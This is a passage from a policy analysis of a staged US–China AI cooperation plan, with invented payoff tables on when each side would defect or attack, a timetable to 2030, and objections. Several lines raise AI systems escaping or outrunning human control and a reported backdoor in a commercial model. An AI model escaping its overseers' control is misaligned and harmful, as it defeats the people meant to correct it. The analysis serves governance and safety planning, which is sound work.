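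**Mutual testing.** This stage should cover only models that are already on sale or free to download. Washington still restricted Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users in July, and MacCarthy and Schonander judge it politically impossible to offer China such access. Even among released models, Chinese ones would be more exposed, because American testers can download most of the leading ones and inspect their internals, while Chinese testers can only send questions to American models. The stage would still be useful because each side is already accusing the other, and joint tests could show which claims are true. Xiao recounts that a Chinese database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

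**Joint safety research.** By the earlier estimate, a shared cluster of 500 Nvidia H100 chips could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about 100 days, so even a small site needs sensors and inspectors. Under the American rules of November, the partners would probably also need an exemption, or would have to use chips that Washington already allows China to buy, of which Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced.

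In a **monitored training run**, the partners train a model together and keep the weights in a jointly guarded building. The model should be below the frontier, meaning no better than the best model that anyone can download for free. A partner that stole the weights would then gain almost nothing from them, though it could still take the training methods.

In a pooled frontier project, the partners merge their leading efforts and shrink their national ones to an agreed size. Each can use the resulting model, but neither can copy it without the other's consent.

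The next table applies the earlier tests to China, the partner that is behind. China stays if what it could take with it plus its head start (K + H) is worth less than its stake plus its future benefits (S + V). China gains from attacking if the loss it averts exceeds 20 plus the stake. The numbers are invented, and China forfeits the same stake whether it leaves or attacks.

| Stage | Gain from leaving (K + H) | Cost of leaving (S + V) | Loss averted by attacking | Cost of attacking |
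|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2. Mutual testing | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Joint research | 4 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 4. Monitored run | 14 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 24 | 40 |
| 5. Frontier project, opening year | 22 with split control, 70 with full copies | 20 + 30 = 50 | 42 | 40 |
| 5. Frontier project, once complete | 22 with split control | 50 + 40 = 90 | 16 | 70 |

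### The step most likely to fail

The plan is most likely to fail when the pooled frontier project opens. If each partner receives a full copy of the weights, China's gain from leaving jumps from 14 to 70, and China would leave. If the partners split control of the weights, the gain is only 22 and China stays, but it has a slight reason to attack (42 against 40) because the project has become powerful enough to frighten it, while China's stake is no larger than during the monitored run. Each government would also be cutting back the national programme it would need if the partnership broke down.

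The partner's record in the earlier stages would be little help in deciding whether to go ahead. In each of the first four stages, a partner would lose more than it gained by leaving, so an unreliable partner would stay just as a reliable one would. The best chance of exposing an unreliable partner would be to find a secret parallel project during the monitored run. If half of unreliable partners had such a project by then, and inspectors found 40 per cent of those projects, a clean result would raise the probability that the partner is reliable from 60 per cent to only 65 per cent.

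The partners therefore have to make the opening safe even if one of them is unreliable. The simplest way is to put more at stake before the project opens. If China had 45 at stake by then, instead of 20, it would lose 75 by leaving and 65 by attacking. It would then stay and have no reason to attack, even with full copies of the weights. That margin of five is far too thin to rely on, so the partners should also use split control. The treaty should also let either partner stay at the monitored run for as long as it likes, so that a government that fears the last stage can decline it instead of sabotaging the project to prevent it.

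The United States, by contrast, could probably train most of the models it might steal, but it has many more chips on which to use China's ideas. If K is 10 and H is 15 for the United States, it would gain 25 and lose 50 by leaving, so it stays. Its greater worry is the secrets it would lose if China left.

A country outside the project has no stake to lose, so it may already have reason to attack at the stage of the monitored run. If it faces the same risks as China does at that stage, attacking would avert a loss of 24 and cause it a loss of 20. The partners should therefore offer outsiders access or admission before that run begins, even though the model would be no better than one outsiders could download.

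### Whether the timetable fits

Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that put the median date at which AI could automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. More recently, the Center for American Progress reported that a leading AI company says its models are already helping to build their successors, and that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter warning that development could outrun human control. Such forecasts have often been wrong, some too early and others too late. But a plan that needs 20 years to reach its last stage would probably finish too late to manage the automation of AI research.

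With a discount factor of 0.9, the pace limit allows the gain from betrayal to grow by less than 11 per cent a year. At that rate, moving from the monitored run to a frontier project would take more than four years with split control and more than 15 with full copies. Moving from the mutual testing stage to a frontier project with split control would take at least 29 years. The partners have to rely on stakes, split control and inspection rather than on screening.

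These measures take time too. By the estimates given earlier, tamper-resistant hardware would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030 if the work began now. A rough calendar might look like this:

| Years | Joint work | What has to be ready first |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Incident channel, mutual testing and joint research, all at once | An exemption from American chip rules, and chip tracking under way |
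| 2028–2029 | Monitored training run | Deposits, offers to outside states, and inspectors who can find planted chips |
| 2030 or later | Pooled frontier project | Tamper-resistant hardware or buildings that both sides guard, and inspections of national data centres |

The plan's schedule falls in the middle of the forecast range for when AI will automate its own research. If that happens in 2028, the partners will have only just begun their monitored run. The United States will also elect a new president that year, who will take office in January 2029 and may not want to continue the project.

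Technical progress also means that a stage defined by a fixed amount of computation allows a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year. If a treaty fixed the joint run at 10²⁴ operations in 2027, by 2030 the partners could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation in 2027. The best public models will have improved too, so the partners should measure each run against them instead of fixing a number. That keeps the prize roughly steady however fast the field moves, although a sudden breakthrough inside the project would still raise it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

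The early stages (the incident channel, the tests and the joint research) can start together, because they expose few assets and reveal little about whether either side will cooperate. Shortening the monitored run would be a mistake, because it is the two countries' only chance to practice guarding valuable weights together. Inspectors will also need that time for their trials.

If the partners froze the joint project for two years while their own companies continued, it would fall about ninefold behind in effective computation, and the last stage would become a bigger jump. A freeze helps only if both countries also slow their national projects, which the Center for American Progress calls pacing. Bessent dismissed the idea in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection applies to pausing alone. Scher and colleagues agree on that point, estimating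 that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a joint pause that nobody enforced on other countries might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. That would be long enough to meet the shorter estimates of how long tamper-resistant hardware will take, but not the longer ones.

**Skipping stages** will be most tempting after a scare, such as an escaped AI system or a rumour that one country is close to a breakthrough. The partners could skip mutual testing without much risk, but skipping the monitored run would mean starting the frontier project with no deposits and untested guards. A clause that let the partners jump ahead in an emergency would also give a partner planning to cheat a reason to wait for an emergency, or even stage one. If the partners want such a clause, it should let them drop waiting periods but never the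 deposits or inspections.

### The case against any joint project

Scher and colleagues think that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, so even a well-run joint laboratory would be building something its owners could not control. In the example above, the benefits of cooperation would shrink to little or become a net loss if the finished system escaped. Goldstein and Salib argue that a laboratory without a rival has time to be careful. But that time helps only if the partners are willing to stop, which two governments would find hard after spending years and billions on a frontier project. Anyone who thinks a careful laboratory would probably still fail should prefer the halt, and use the monitored run to practise verification.

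Other sceptics want to protect America's lead in AI. Bessent argues that American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls to keep the maximum lead over China but still supports talks on safety. On this view, a joint project gives away an advantage in return for promises. The strength of this objection depends on how long the lead would last and what it would be worth, and the evidence on both is mixed. Current policy clearly reflects this view, though, since Washington has just made it harder for Chinese companies even to rent advanced chips.

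MacCarthy and Schonander worry that the early steps could fail if American officials treat the talks as the opening of a grand bargain. Each side would then start trading concessions on chips and open models, and if the bargain failed, a useful exchange about testing could fail with it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said before the Shenzhen meeting that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

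This worry conflicts with Schelling's argument that partners are more willing to start when they can see what lasting trust would be worth, and with the advice to announce the terms for outsiders early. A reasonable compromise is to make each early stage worthwhile on its own, with no commitment to continue, and to leave discussion of the frontier project to unofficial meetings of experts from both countries, which Xiao says are already discussing many of the technical questions. Officials could then work on the incident channel and joint tests without agreeing on where they lead. Governments that later preferred a halt over a joint laboratory could use the same chip records, inspectors and emergency contacts.
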